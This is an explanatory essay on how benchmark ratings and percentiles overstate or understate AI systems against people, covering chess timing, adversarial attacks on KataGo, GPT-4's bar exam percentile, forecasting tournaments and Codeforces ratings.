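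Programs first beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in fast games. In May 1994 Fritz 3 won a five-minute game against him in Munich. That August Chess Genius knocked him out of a London tournament in which each player had 25 minutes per game. Deep Blue beat him in a match at classical speed three years later.

The order makes sense if programs gain less from extra time than people do. Grace estimated that chess programs gain 30 to 60 Elo points per doubling of hardware, and doubling the thinking time has much the same effect as doubling the speed. Going from blitz to classical chess doubles the thinking time 4.6 times, which would add 140 to 275 points to a program's strength and about 500 to a person's. The program would therefore be about 225 to 360 points stronger relative to people in blitz than in classical chess. At the 46 points a year that programs gained before 1997, that is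 five to eight years of progress. This estimate is rough. The actual gap, from 1994 to 1997, was shorter, partly because Deep Blue was much faster than a personal computer. Still, someone who concluded from the 1994 results that computers had overtaken the best human players would have been wrong about classical chess, which decided the world title.

It is much harder to date the point at which programs overtook people in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows players to consult programs, so its results mostly compare people who have computer help. In 2005 the correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel won both games of a match against Hydra, the program that beat Michael Adams the same year, but Nickel could use other programs. The match is evidence that a person with several programs could outplay one program, but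 it provides little evidence about an unaided person. If people kept gaining more than programs from each doubling of time, unaided players would have stayed ahead in correspondence chess for some years after 1997. That is a long extrapolation, because nobody knows how much a person gains from a third day on the same move.

### A program trained to beat KataGo

The clock changes a rating by changing how well people play. Researchers showed that the choice of opponent could have a far larger effect in Go.

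Two Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, each trying to surround more territory. A player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, cannot be captured. KataGo, an open-source program first published in 2019, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, and a search to explore where those moves lead. Its developers measure the amount of search in visits per move, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

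Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The adversary started from a random network, played all its games against fixed copies of KataGo, and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. Because a random network would lose every game to a strong opponent, the researchers began with an early, weak version of KataGo. As the adversary's win rate rose, they switched to stronger versions and then let KataGo search more.

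The first adversary exploited a quirk of the computer rules by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game with the adversary ahead on points. It won 99.9% of its games after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

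Repeating the training against this patched version produced a different method. The new adversary induces KataGo to connect its stones in a large ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds and captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its own chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture. Human players see the danger easily.

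This cyclic attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at that setting. More search helped KataGo only slowly. The adversary won 82% of 50 games at a million visits, and still won 72% at ten million, which takes over an hour a move on good consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

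One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player, studied the adversary's games and then carried out the attack without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a professional to beat practically anyone. In Asia Business Daily's 2023 report *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI*, whose headline reverses the result, Pelrine said that intermediate amateurs could learn the tactic. Other players have since used it against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt, all separately developed Go programs.

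### Why KataGo's rating hid the weakness

The adversary is a poor Go player, and amateurs beat it. But its 97.3% score against KataGo implies an Elo rating about 620 points above KataGo's, which is itself far above the professionals'. Amateurs would then need a rating above the adversary's, even though they rank below professionals. Elo puts every player on one line, so it can't represent a circle of results like rock-paper-scissors. Such circles are rare among strong human players, and Wang and colleagues note an argument from earlier research that real games have fewer of them as skill rises.

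The weakness could also have come up in ordinary play with hardly any effect on the rating. Suppose KataGo scores 99% against some group of players, and one game in every thousand is against somebody who knows the cyclic attack, against whom it scores only 3%. Its overall score falls from 99% to 98.9%, which lowers its rating by about 16 points, too few for anyone to notice. In practice there seem to have been no such games. Enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo as a sparring partner and analysis tool for about three years, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the flaw. A player trying to play well has little reason to attempt a strategy that loses to any competent human.

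KataGo's training had the same gap. It learned from games against itself, and because both sides misjudged the ring, neither tried to exploit the error and training did not correct it. A rating is an average over the opponents a player has met. It is a good guide to results against ordinary opponents, but it was not designed to measure how a program does against someone searching for its weaknesses.

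*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that, given the human wins, Go programs should not be called "superhuman". Most of this disagreement is about definitions. KataGo outperforms every human against ordinary opponents, but it also makes losing blunders that a club player would avoid. It was correct to forecast that programs would beat the best professionals, but not that they would be at least as reliable as professionals in every position. Wang and colleagues warn that similar failures in automated trading or self-driving vehicles could be disastrous, though they acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

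### Attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the same attack.

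Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether any straightforward defence would hold. They first attacked later versions of KataGo, which had received more than twice as much of the developers' corrective training. A retrained cyclic adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 version. After the developers added positions from these new attacks to the training, another retrained adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 visits. The researchers also found an unrelated attack that induced the December version to give away two stones for nothing. It won 91% of games at 512 visits but worked less well against deeper search.

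For the next defence, they ran nine rounds of training KataGo to beat the current adversary and then training the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. The final KataGo defeated all the earlier adversaries, but the last one still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A new adversary, trained without access to the intermediate versions and with less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defended program, won 81% at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence did make attacks harder.

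Tseng and colleagues also tested an explanation that KataGo's developer had suggested. KataGo's network was convolutional, so it read the board by combining information from small neighborhoods. It might have learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that rule might fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a kind of network in which any part of the board can directly influence any other. The program reached about the level of the best humans, but a retrained adversary beat it in 78% of games.

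| Program attacked | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, some training on cyclic positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

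The rows are not a strict time series, because the amount of search varies and each adversary trained separately, but in every case a new attack worked often enough to matter. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack and hard to defend against an attacker who can train again. Because the type of network is not the sole cause, they suspect self-play, since a program that only plays against itself may never explore the strategies that would expose its errors.

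### Shin Jin-seo's match in July 2026

The newest KataGo version in those experiments dates from May 2024, and its developers have kept training it. The best-known test since then was a July 2026 match in Seoul, which had a different purpose. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1, receiving a handicap in every game. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* described Shin as the first human to defeat KataGo, which overlooks Pelrine's wins without a handicap.

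KataGo gave Shin two stones at the start. It had to play each move within 20 seconds, while Shin had five hours, according to Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). The final lasted 221 moves, about half of them Shin's, so he could spend an average of about 160 seconds on each, eight times KataGo's limit. Yangcheng Evening News' *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) reports that KataGo ran on four consumer graphics cards and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

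Shin lost the first game. KataGo's unexpected opening upset his preparation, and a small mistake around move 90 forced him into a fight he could not win. In the second game, he steered into a long standard sequence that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up, as Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) describes. He won that game by 4.5 points and the decider by 11.5. Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) credits a strategy of avoiding fights and playing for territory, which is sound Go and unrelated to the cyclic attack.

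Observers had expected less of Shin. Guancha cites Korean reports that KataGo had beaten other professionals overwhelmingly at the same handicap, and that insiders would have counted a single win as a success. Lantz, in *go lives*, calls two stones a slight advantage, roughly one extra move, but Guancha reports that Shin began the final with an 18.5-point lead and an estimated 99% chance of winning. That estimate presumably assumes that both sides play as well as the program, and Shin had lost the first game from the same starting handicap.

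A handicap is still a sensible way to measure the distance between people and a much stronger program. When one side wins every game, the Elo formula gives an infinite lead, and it takes thousands of games to distinguish a 99% win rate from a slightly higher one. Giving the person extra stones or removing one of the program's rooks brings the score back to a range where the formula works. Shin's 2–1 win with two stones and five hours corresponds to a 120-point lead under those conditions, although three games leave a very wide margin of error.

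The winning margins give more information about the gap. If the handicap was worth 18.5 points in each game, KataGo made up about 14 points in the second and 7 in the third. Shin would have lost both games with the same play from an even start.

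## GPT-4's bar exam percentile and the choice of comparison group

A percentile depends on the comparison group. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that its new language model, GPT-4, had scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, and the claim was widely repeated. Most US states require people to pass the bar exam before they can practice law. GPT-4's score was high enough to pass, but the 90th percentile came from a sitting in which most candidates had probably failed before. The same score ranks slightly below the middle of the people who pass.

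### Where the 90th percentile came from

The Uniform Bar Exam takes 12 hours over two days and is scored out of 400 points. Half the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the rest come from six essays and two longer tasks, such as writing a legal memo from a file of documents. Each state sets its own pass mark, between 260 and 273.

Two law professors, Daniel Katz and Michael Bommarito, and colleagues from the legal AI company Casetext gave GPT-4 the bar exam. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz et al., 2024) reports a score of 297. OpenAI reported 298 because it counted one more point on the multiple-choice half.

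Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for the source of GPT-4's percentile. OpenAI's technical report listed sources for the percentiles on other exams but not for this one, and the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, doesn't publish percentiles. The only source Martínez found was a footnote in the March 2023 draft of the Katz study, which placed GPT-4 near the 90th percentile on a chart from a recent exam. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), the researchers' benchmark was the February 2019 Illinois exam. Illinois used its own, similar exam until that year and published charts for converting scores to percentiles. On the February chart, 300 points is at the 90th percentile.

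Most people who take the bar exam in February failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam. Repeaters also pass less often than first-time takers, at 35% compared with 62% in Illinois in February 2023. The median score on the 2019 February chart was about 264, below the most common pass mark of 270, while the median on the July chart was about 282.

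Other results from GPT-4's launch gave reason to doubt its bar exam percentile, although OpenAI had described its percentiles as conservative. GPT-4 gained 80 percentile points over its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on the bar exam, but only 40 on the law school admission test. On the writing section of the GRE, a graduate admission test, it scored at about the 54th percentile, the same as GPT-3.5.

### The same score against other candidates

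On Illinois's July 2018 chart, 290 points is at the 59th percentile and 300 at the 70th, so GPT-4's 298 is at about the 68th. Even this group includes many repeat takers, who make up about 23% of July candidates nationally and average 16 points less than first-time takers on the multiple-choice half.

Nobody publishes the distribution of scores among first-time takers, so Martínez estimated it. The mean multiple-choice score for this group is 143.8. Examiners scale the essay half to have about the same mean, which gives 287.6 for the whole exam. Martínez assumed that scores follow a normal distribution and worked out its spread from New York's pass mark and pass rate:

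standard deviation = (pass mark − mean) / z

Here z is the point on the standard normal curve with the same share of people below it as failed the exam. The resulting percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. The rest is short arithmetic:

- GPT-4's score: (298 − 287.6) / 35 = 0.30, which is above 62% of first-time takers.
- The usual pass mark: (270 − 287.6) / 35 = −0.50, which is above 31% of them.

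Of every 100 first-time takers, about 31 fail and 69 pass. GPT-4 outscores 62 of the 100, but half of those 62 are the people who failed. Among the 69 who passed, it outscores 31, or 45%.

Martínez's tables and results put GPT-4 at the 45th percentile among people who passed, but the abstract gives the 48th. A score of exactly 300 would be at the 48th, so rounding may explain the difference. The estimate doesn't depend heavily on the standard deviation. It would be about the 50th percentile with a standard deviation of 30 and about the 41st with 40. A more serious weakness is that the calculation combines a national mean with one state's pass rate.

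| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, February 2019 | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| Illinois, July 2018 | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers, estimated | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed, estimated | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's percentile drops most on the written half, where it scored 140. About 42 of 100 first-time takers score lower than that, but about 31 of them are below 135, half the usual pass mark. Removing those 31 leaves GPT-4 ahead of about 15% of the rest. This figure is rougher than the others because passing depends on the total score, so someone can pass with fewer than 135 points on the written half by doing well on the multiple-choice half, as Martínez acknowledges.

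Reports of the result often omitted or misstated the comparison group. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, from Katz's own university, gave the 90th percentile for GPT-4's 75% score on the multiple-choice questions without saying who the other candidates were. In covering the correction, Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* placed GPT-4's essays in the 15th percentile of first-time takers, but Martínez puts them in the 42nd percentile of that group.

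### How firm the score is

Changing the comparison group does not affect GPT-4's score of 298, but there are also doubts about the score itself. The result for the multiple-choice half replicated closely when Martínez gave GPT-4 the questions another 50 times. It answered 75.6% correctly, compared with 75.7% in the original study.

The wording of the prompt mattered more. When Martínez simply asked GPT-4 to answer each question, it got 70.9% right. With a detailed prompt that included sample questions and explained answers, it got 79.5%. These results convert to about 150 and 164 points, the 48th and 82nd percentiles among people who passed. It is hard to say which prompt makes the fairer comparison, since most human candidates also spend months practicing on sample questions or take courses.

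The essay marks are much less certain. Two of the Katz study's authors, a law professor and a licensed attorney, agreed on a mark out of six for each answer. They compared the answers with successful ones published by Maryland, which does not disclose their marks. Official graders follow a detailed rubric, train for the job and first mark 30 practice essays to make sure they agree. Katz and Bommarito's team had no such procedure, and the two authors knew they were marking a machine's work. The team also gave GPT-4 each part of a question separately, while human candidates see the whole question at once.

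They also used a simple method to convert marks into points. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of six on both the essays and the longer tasks, so it received 70% of the available points, or 84 of 120 for the essays and 56 of 80 for the tasks. In a real exam, the points depend on how well other candidates write. The shortcut is plausible near the pass mark, since graders generally treat a four as a pass and four sixths of the 200 written points is 133, but it is a poor guide to where GPT-4 stands among good candidates. Martínez calculates that a written score nine points lower would put GPT-4 at the 24th percentile of first-time takers on that half of the exam.

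Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their marking was partly subjective. They say they marked conservatively, and that outside lawyers who looked at samples gave the same or higher marks. They published all the answers so that readers could judge for themselves. Their main conclusion holds even if the marking was somewhat generous, because GPT-4 would still have passed in most states with 28 fewer points.

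Katz and Bommarito defended the 90th percentile when Reuters asked them about Martínez's paper in May 2023. They called it conservative because they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and used pre-pandemic results, and they thought the pandemic had set law students back. Neither point accounts for the repeaters in the February group. If students were weaker after the pandemic, GPT-4's percentile would be somewhat higher, but Martínez's estimate for first-time takers already uses a mean published in 2022. Both sides agreed that the lack of official score distributions makes any conversion difficult.

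### What the exam predicts for people and for models

Most people who take the bar exam have spent at least seven years in higher education, usually including three at law school. The exam tests only some of what they learned, but it still works as a rough check of their legal skills, because people who know the rules well enough to pass have generally also practiced finding cases, reading contracts and writing arguments. GPT-4 learned the rules without that background, so its score is weaker evidence that it has those other skills.

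GPT-4's recall also makes the comparison harder. Human candidates take the exam without books, but GPT-4 learned from an enormous amount of text, and Martínez argues that it was in effect taking an open-book exam. OpenAI searched the training data for the exam questions and found none, so GPT-4 probably had not memorized the answers. It still had an advantage, because the legal rules that the questions test appear in many textbooks and court decisions.

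Much of the exam is also unlike legal work. It covers general principles instead of the law of any one state, and lawyers rarely answer multiple-choice questions. Essay writing is closer to what they do, and it is where GPT-4 did worst relative to people who passed.

The longer tasks are the closest to legal practice, and the evidence on them is more favorable to GPT-4. Candidates must work only from the supplied documents, even where these contradict real law. Katz and colleagues expected GPT-4 to fall back on the law in its training data, and were surprised at how well it kept to the documents. They graded these tasks themselves, so the result is encouraging evidence that GPT-4 has this skill but poor evidence for a percentile.

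A high score on the bar exam means less than one on a competitive test, because candidates only need to pass and employers rarely care by how much. In David Alexander's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (2024), Martínez compares candidates to recruits who must run a mile in seven minutes and have no reason to train for six. Some of the lawyers GPT-4 outscored could presumably have done much better if a higher score had mattered.

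GPT-4's strengths also followed a different pattern from people's. The average candidate did best in constitutional law, with 72% correct, and GPT-4 got 69%. In contracts, GPT-4 got 88% against the candidates' 70%. In torts, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, it got 65% against 71%, and it ranked the correct answer last of the four in about 15% of those questions. GPT-4's overall average of 76% doesn't show these differences. It also can't measure the kind of invented content that Reynolds describes in later legal-research tools, which had to find and cite sources instead of picking an answer.

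The bar exam supported one good forecast. In 2022, Bommarito and Katz gave the multiple-choice questions to OpenAI's models and found that the best one came close to passing. They extrapolated from the improvement between versions and predicted that a model would pass within 18 months. GPT-4 passed within a few months. The forecast concerned only the exam score, so it didn't depend on whether a model that passed would make a good lawyer. The 90th percentile, by contrast, made GPT-4 look like a better lawyer than anyone had shown it to be.

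### Bots against professional forecasters

Forecasting tournaments avoid several of the exam's problems. Since 2024, the forecasting site Metaculus has run a series of tournaments in which AI systems answer questions whose outcomes nobody knows yet, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. A team of ten professional forecasters answers some of the same questions. The AI systems cannot see the professionals' forecasts, and Metaculus judges both by what actually happens.

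Measuring forecasting skill also requires comparing a forecaster with others who answered the same questions. Scott Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that what an 85% success rate means depends entirely on how hard the questions are, since anyone can predict that the sun will rise.

For each question, Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten best bots, chosen by their results on questions that the Pros did not answer. On yes-or-no questions it takes the median. It does the same for the Pros and compares the two teams. The head-to-head score for such a question is:

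bots' score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

Both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. If the Pros gave it 80% and the bots gave it 65%, the bots score about −21. If the bots gave it 79.8%, they score about −0.25.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
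| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.6 to 6.0 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest score with a p-value of 0.935, and the last interval is calculated from that p-value. The data are consistent with a small lead for either side, but they rule out a gap close to the 20 points that Metaculus measured in spring 2025.

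This comparison tracked progress better than the bar exam percentile because the two teams did the same work at the same time. The questions were new each season, so a bot couldn't recall the answers from its training text. The comparison group stayed at ten professionals, so a change in the score wasn't caused by a switch to weaker opponents. The comparison also measured what someone who hires a forecaster wants, which is a probability for a future event.

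Backtests, in which a model forecasts events that have already happened, do not prevent it from recalling the outcome. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses and about 80 outside sources, covers several claims that AI had matched top forecasters on such questions. One system narrowly beat the human crowd on 177 old Metaculus questions, but the result did not hold up in an informal test on other questions. Search results can also leak the outcome, and a model told to ignore information from its training forecasts quite differently from one that was never trained on it.

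Even with a good comparison group, progress may not follow a smooth trend. The bots' scores in the first four seasons showed no improvement relative to the Pros, and a forecaster looking only at those scores might have expected the gap to last. Robert de Neufville, a skilled forecaster, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people and might be the wrong tool for forecasting. He now thinks they are close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). In the meantime, better underlying models added about 0.9 points a month on Metaculus's scale for individual forecasters. The five best bots in the fall of 2025 gained another 5 to 11 points from the software around the model, which searches for news, checks the reasoning and averages several attempts.

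The result also depends on which bots make up the team. In summer 2026, the median of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, compared with −0.26 for the ten best. Nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot in spring 2026, and four of ten did in the summer. The claim that bots have caught up with professionals therefore holds for a small team of the best bots but not for a typical bot.

Top forecasters already use AI for research, so the bots are competing with people who have AI assistance, as correspondence chess players do. In an experiment with 991 people, access to an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved forecasting accuracy by 24 to 28%. If the Pros gain similarly, the gap understates how far the bots have moved past what unaided people could do in 2024.

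### Taking part and keeping up

AI systems took the first two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). No AI had previously won the contest, which is open to people and bots. This result was more striking than the Pros' 0.26-point lead but weaker evidence about skill. On August 20, bots had been first, fourth and fifth, and people second and third. De Neufville, who works with a company that enters a bot, calls such results closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head tests.

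Part of the difference is that the ranking rewards people who answer many questions. In the spring 2026 Cup, one of Metaculus's own bots finished 33rd of 1,130 entrants, at about the 97th percentile. Only 54 entrants had forecast on more than 75% of the questions, and the bot was also 33rd among those, at about the 39th percentile. As with the bar exam, the larger comparison group was weaker, in this case because most of its members had answered only some of the questions.

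Metaculus has a reason to rank by total points, since someone who answers only a few questions can get a high average by luck. In its spring tournament for bots, one entrant had one of the five best average scores, possibly by luck, but finished 41st because it answered only 51 of 297 questions. Ranking by totals favors entrants who answer many questions, which is much easier for a program than for a person with a job.

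Frequent updating gives bots a similar advantage. The contest against the Pros counts the forecast standing at one set time, so a forecaster gains nothing by revising it later. Metaculus's usual tournament score covers the whole time a question is open. If the Cup uses it, a bot that notices news overnight scores higher than a person who checks once a week. De Neufville describes a bot that followed Vatican newsletters for a question about the Pope's travel and read election results in Amharic for another. He estimates that an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. This advantage matters to a client who needs current forecasts, but a forecast of when AI will match human judgment has to separate it from accuracy on equal information. The Pro contest comes closer to doing that.

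### ForecastBench and the limits of parity

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081. The institute extrapolated from the models' past rate of improvement and estimated that they would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

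In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, where parity means that the data no longer distinguish the models from superforecasters. The extrapolation was about four months late, a small error for a forecast of this kind. It worked because the institute had a series of scores on one scale and a fixed human score for the models to reach.

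Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disagrees. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the AI forecasts are anchored to market prices. It describes a case in which superforecasters hardly moved their forecast after prominent news and turned out to be right, and argues that an AI tied to the market would have moved with it. The company also hasn't found models equal to superforecasters in its own client work, though it calls that sample small. It has an obvious interest in the answer, but its point about markets is fair. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where a model that copies the current price would do well without much judgment of its own.

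Parity on short, clear questions may not extend to other kinds either. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Scott Alexander reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Conditional questions, such as how likely a market crash is if a particular party wins an election, are closer to what a government needs to know when deciding on a policy. Researchers he spoke to expected steady improvement but thought models were still behind the best people.

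Two forecasters can also tie while both are badly wrong. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI solved one in September.

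## Codeforces ratings of language models

Programming contests have a chess-like Elo scale and a steady supply of new problems. On Codeforces, the best-known contest site, hundreds or thousands of people at a time write programs to solve algorithmic puzzles. In December 2024 OpenAI reported that its model o3 had a Codeforces rating of 2727. A post quoted in thezvi's *o3, Oh My* took this to mean that o3 equaled the 175th-best competitive programmer in the world and called the result "absolutely superhuman". Ratings like this one showed that models were improving very quickly, but any one model's rating could be off by hundreds of points.

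### How a model gets a rating

A Codeforces round usually has six to nine problems. A program earns credit only if it passes all the site's tests for a problem within limits on running time and memory. Contestants are ranked by the problems they solve, but their scores drop if they take longer or submit failed attempts, so two people who solve the same problems can finish far apart.

Codeforces updates participants' ratings after each round. The ratings work much like chess ratings, but they predict who will finish ahead in a round. Problems are rated on the same scale, as in the Rasch model, so a person has an even chance of solving a problem whose rating equals their own. Rounds come in four divisions, from Division 1, the hardest, for people rated 1900 or more, to Division 4, for people rated 1400 or less.

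Codeforces restricts the use of AI in live rounds, so researchers estimate a model's rating from past ones. Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeElo*, sent each model's programs to the site's own judge, worked out the score they would have earned, and found the rank m that this score would have taken among the human contestants. The model's rating r is the solution of:

m = sum over all contestants of 1 / (1 + 10^((r − ri)/400))

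Here ri is the rating of contestant i. Each term is the probability that contestant i finishes ahead of a contestant rated r, so the sum is the expected number of people who finish ahead. That number is one less than the expected rank, which makes little difference in a large field.

Suppose 300 people enter a round, 100 of them rated 2000, 100 rated 1600 and 100 rated 1200, and the model's score would have put it 60th. A computer finds r by trying values. For r = 2000:

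- People rated 2000 each finish ahead with probability 0.5, which makes 50 people.
- People rated 1600 do so with probability 1/(1 + 10), which makes about 9.
- People rated 1200 do so with probability 1/(1 + 100), which makes about 1.

The total is 60, so the model's rating is 2000. Finishing 150th would have given it a rating of 1600, and finishing 10th about 2400. A place near the top is worth more rating points than a place in the middle.

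Ratings from single rounds typically had a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points, so Quan and colleagues averaged 54 rounds, which reduced it to about 50 points. *Solvita* (2026) uses the same approach and presents its figures as estimates, not official account ratings.

### Submission order, division and repeat runs

In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested how much language models' Codeforces ratings depend on the test setup. They collected 37 rounds from 2025 and ran five models, including DeepSeek v3.1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, on eight of those rounds, two from each division.

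A failed attempt lowers the score only if it comes before the correct one. Researchers often ask a model for several solutions to the same problem, and these have no natural order, so the researchers have to choose which to submit first. Zheng, Dong and colleagues compared a model's rating when a correct solution comes first with its rating when all the failures come first. The difference was 394 points for Qwen3 in one Division 2 round, but the average difference was much smaller. For DeepSeek v3.1, the average grew from 17 to 70 points as the number of solutions per problem increased from three to nine, because more attempts allow more failures.

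The choice of division mattered most. DeepSeek v3.1 received 2070 in Division 2 but only 948 in Division 4, which has the easiest contests. A rating taken from the standings depends on who else competes. If 1,000 people all rated 1400 enter a round, the formula gives a model in 3rd place about 2400 and one in 31st place about 2000. Many people solve every problem in an easy round, so a few failed attempts can drop a strong model dozens of places. This experiment also submitted the failures first, which makes the effect larger. Weaker models can show the opposite pattern. Quan and colleagues put OpenAI's o1-mini at 1197 in rounds that combined Divisions 1 and 2, and at 1906 in Division 3.

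Repeat runs differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random and may solve a problem in one run but not another. Over the same eight rounds, MiniMax-M2 averaged 1832 in its first run and 1483 in its third, while Kimi K2 stayed between 1919 and 1948. In one Division 1 round, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in one run and none in another, which changed its rating for that round by 1348 points.

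These are the largest differences the researchers found, and they used only two rounds per division. Averaging over dozens of rounds, as CodeElo does, would remove most of the random variation but not the effects of division and submission order, which shift a model's rating in the same direction every time.

DeepSeek reported a Codeforces rating of 2029 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and later gave 1530 for the same version. Zheng, Dong and colleagues cite the gap as a sign of how unreliable the ratings are. The model card reproduced in NVIDIA's *DeepSeek R1 0528* labels the lower figure as a Division 1 rating, so a different choice of rounds probably explains much of the gap. The same card gives 1930 for the updated model of May 2025. A forecaster who compared this with the original 2029 would conclude that the model had become worse, although its Division 1 rating had risen by 400 points.

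### Fast solutions to easier problems

When OpenAI announced o3's Codeforces rating of 2727, it had published few details of its method. The Codeforces user raoxj (2024) argued in *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models* that a model could reach that rating without solving any problem of that difficulty. The later a contestant solves a problem, the fewer points it earns. In a three-hour round, a solution after an hour and a quarter earns about 80% of the full points, and one in the last minute earns about 52%. People usually solve the hardest problems within their reach late, so they earn much less than full points for them. A model that solves everything it can in the first minute gets full points for all the easier problems, and this can make up for the harder ones it misses.

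raoxj looked up the score that had earned a performance rating of about 2727 in each of eight recent rounds, then counted the problems that an instant, error-free solver would need to match it. In one Division 1 round, 3,120 points were enough. The first three problems and a 75% chance of solving the fourth, rated 2200, would have reached that score. In the seven rounds whose problems already had ratings, the hardest problem the model needed was rated between 2100 and 2500. Assuming one failed attempt per problem raised the required success rate but left the list of problems unchanged.

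The argument is sound for any rating that assumes models solve problems instantly. Quan and colleagues assumed that models submit within the first minute. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on the model of the same name, ignored time penalties and used 53 problems from Division 2, which is for people rated 2100 or less. It gave the model a rating of 2489 but warned that such ratings may not be directly comparable with human ones.

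The argument does not fit o3, however, because OpenAI removed most of the speed advantage from its rating. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), published two months after o3 was announced, gives the model a rating of 2724. For each problem o3 solved, it received the median score of the people who solved that problem with the same number of failed attempts. Its real solving times would have produced a higher rating.

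The results for each problem also show that o3 could solve very hard ones. In 12 rounds it solved 9 of the 32 problems rated above 2727, while a person rated 2727 would solve about four of them, by the definition of problem ratings. This comparison somewhat overstates o3's ability. A problem late in a round can have a high rating just because few people have time to reach it, whereas o3 could work on all the problems at once.

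The model's results did not follow the human order of difficulty. It solved a problem rated 3400 but failed one rated 2000. OpenAI generated 1,162 candidate solutions for every problem, ranked them with a learned scoring function and submitted up to ten. Only one candidate was correct for the problem rated 2000, and for two of the nine very hard problems, fewer than 15 were. The rating therefore measures the model combined with a large amount of computing and a good method of choosing among its answers.

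OpenAI placed o3 among the top 200 active contestants but said that the best human contestants, who solved more than 85% of the problems in the rounds they entered, were still much stronger.

### Who the percentiles count

OpenAI put o3's rating at the 99.8th percentile. Codeforces has many casual users, including people practicing for job interviews, so a high percentile is easier to reach there than among serious competitors. Quan and colleagues collected the public ratings of all participants in November 2024. The median was 1073, and the 99th percentile was 2157. About one participant in seven had a rating between 348 and 437. Most of them had probably entered only one round, since new accounts start at zero and climb over the first few rounds.

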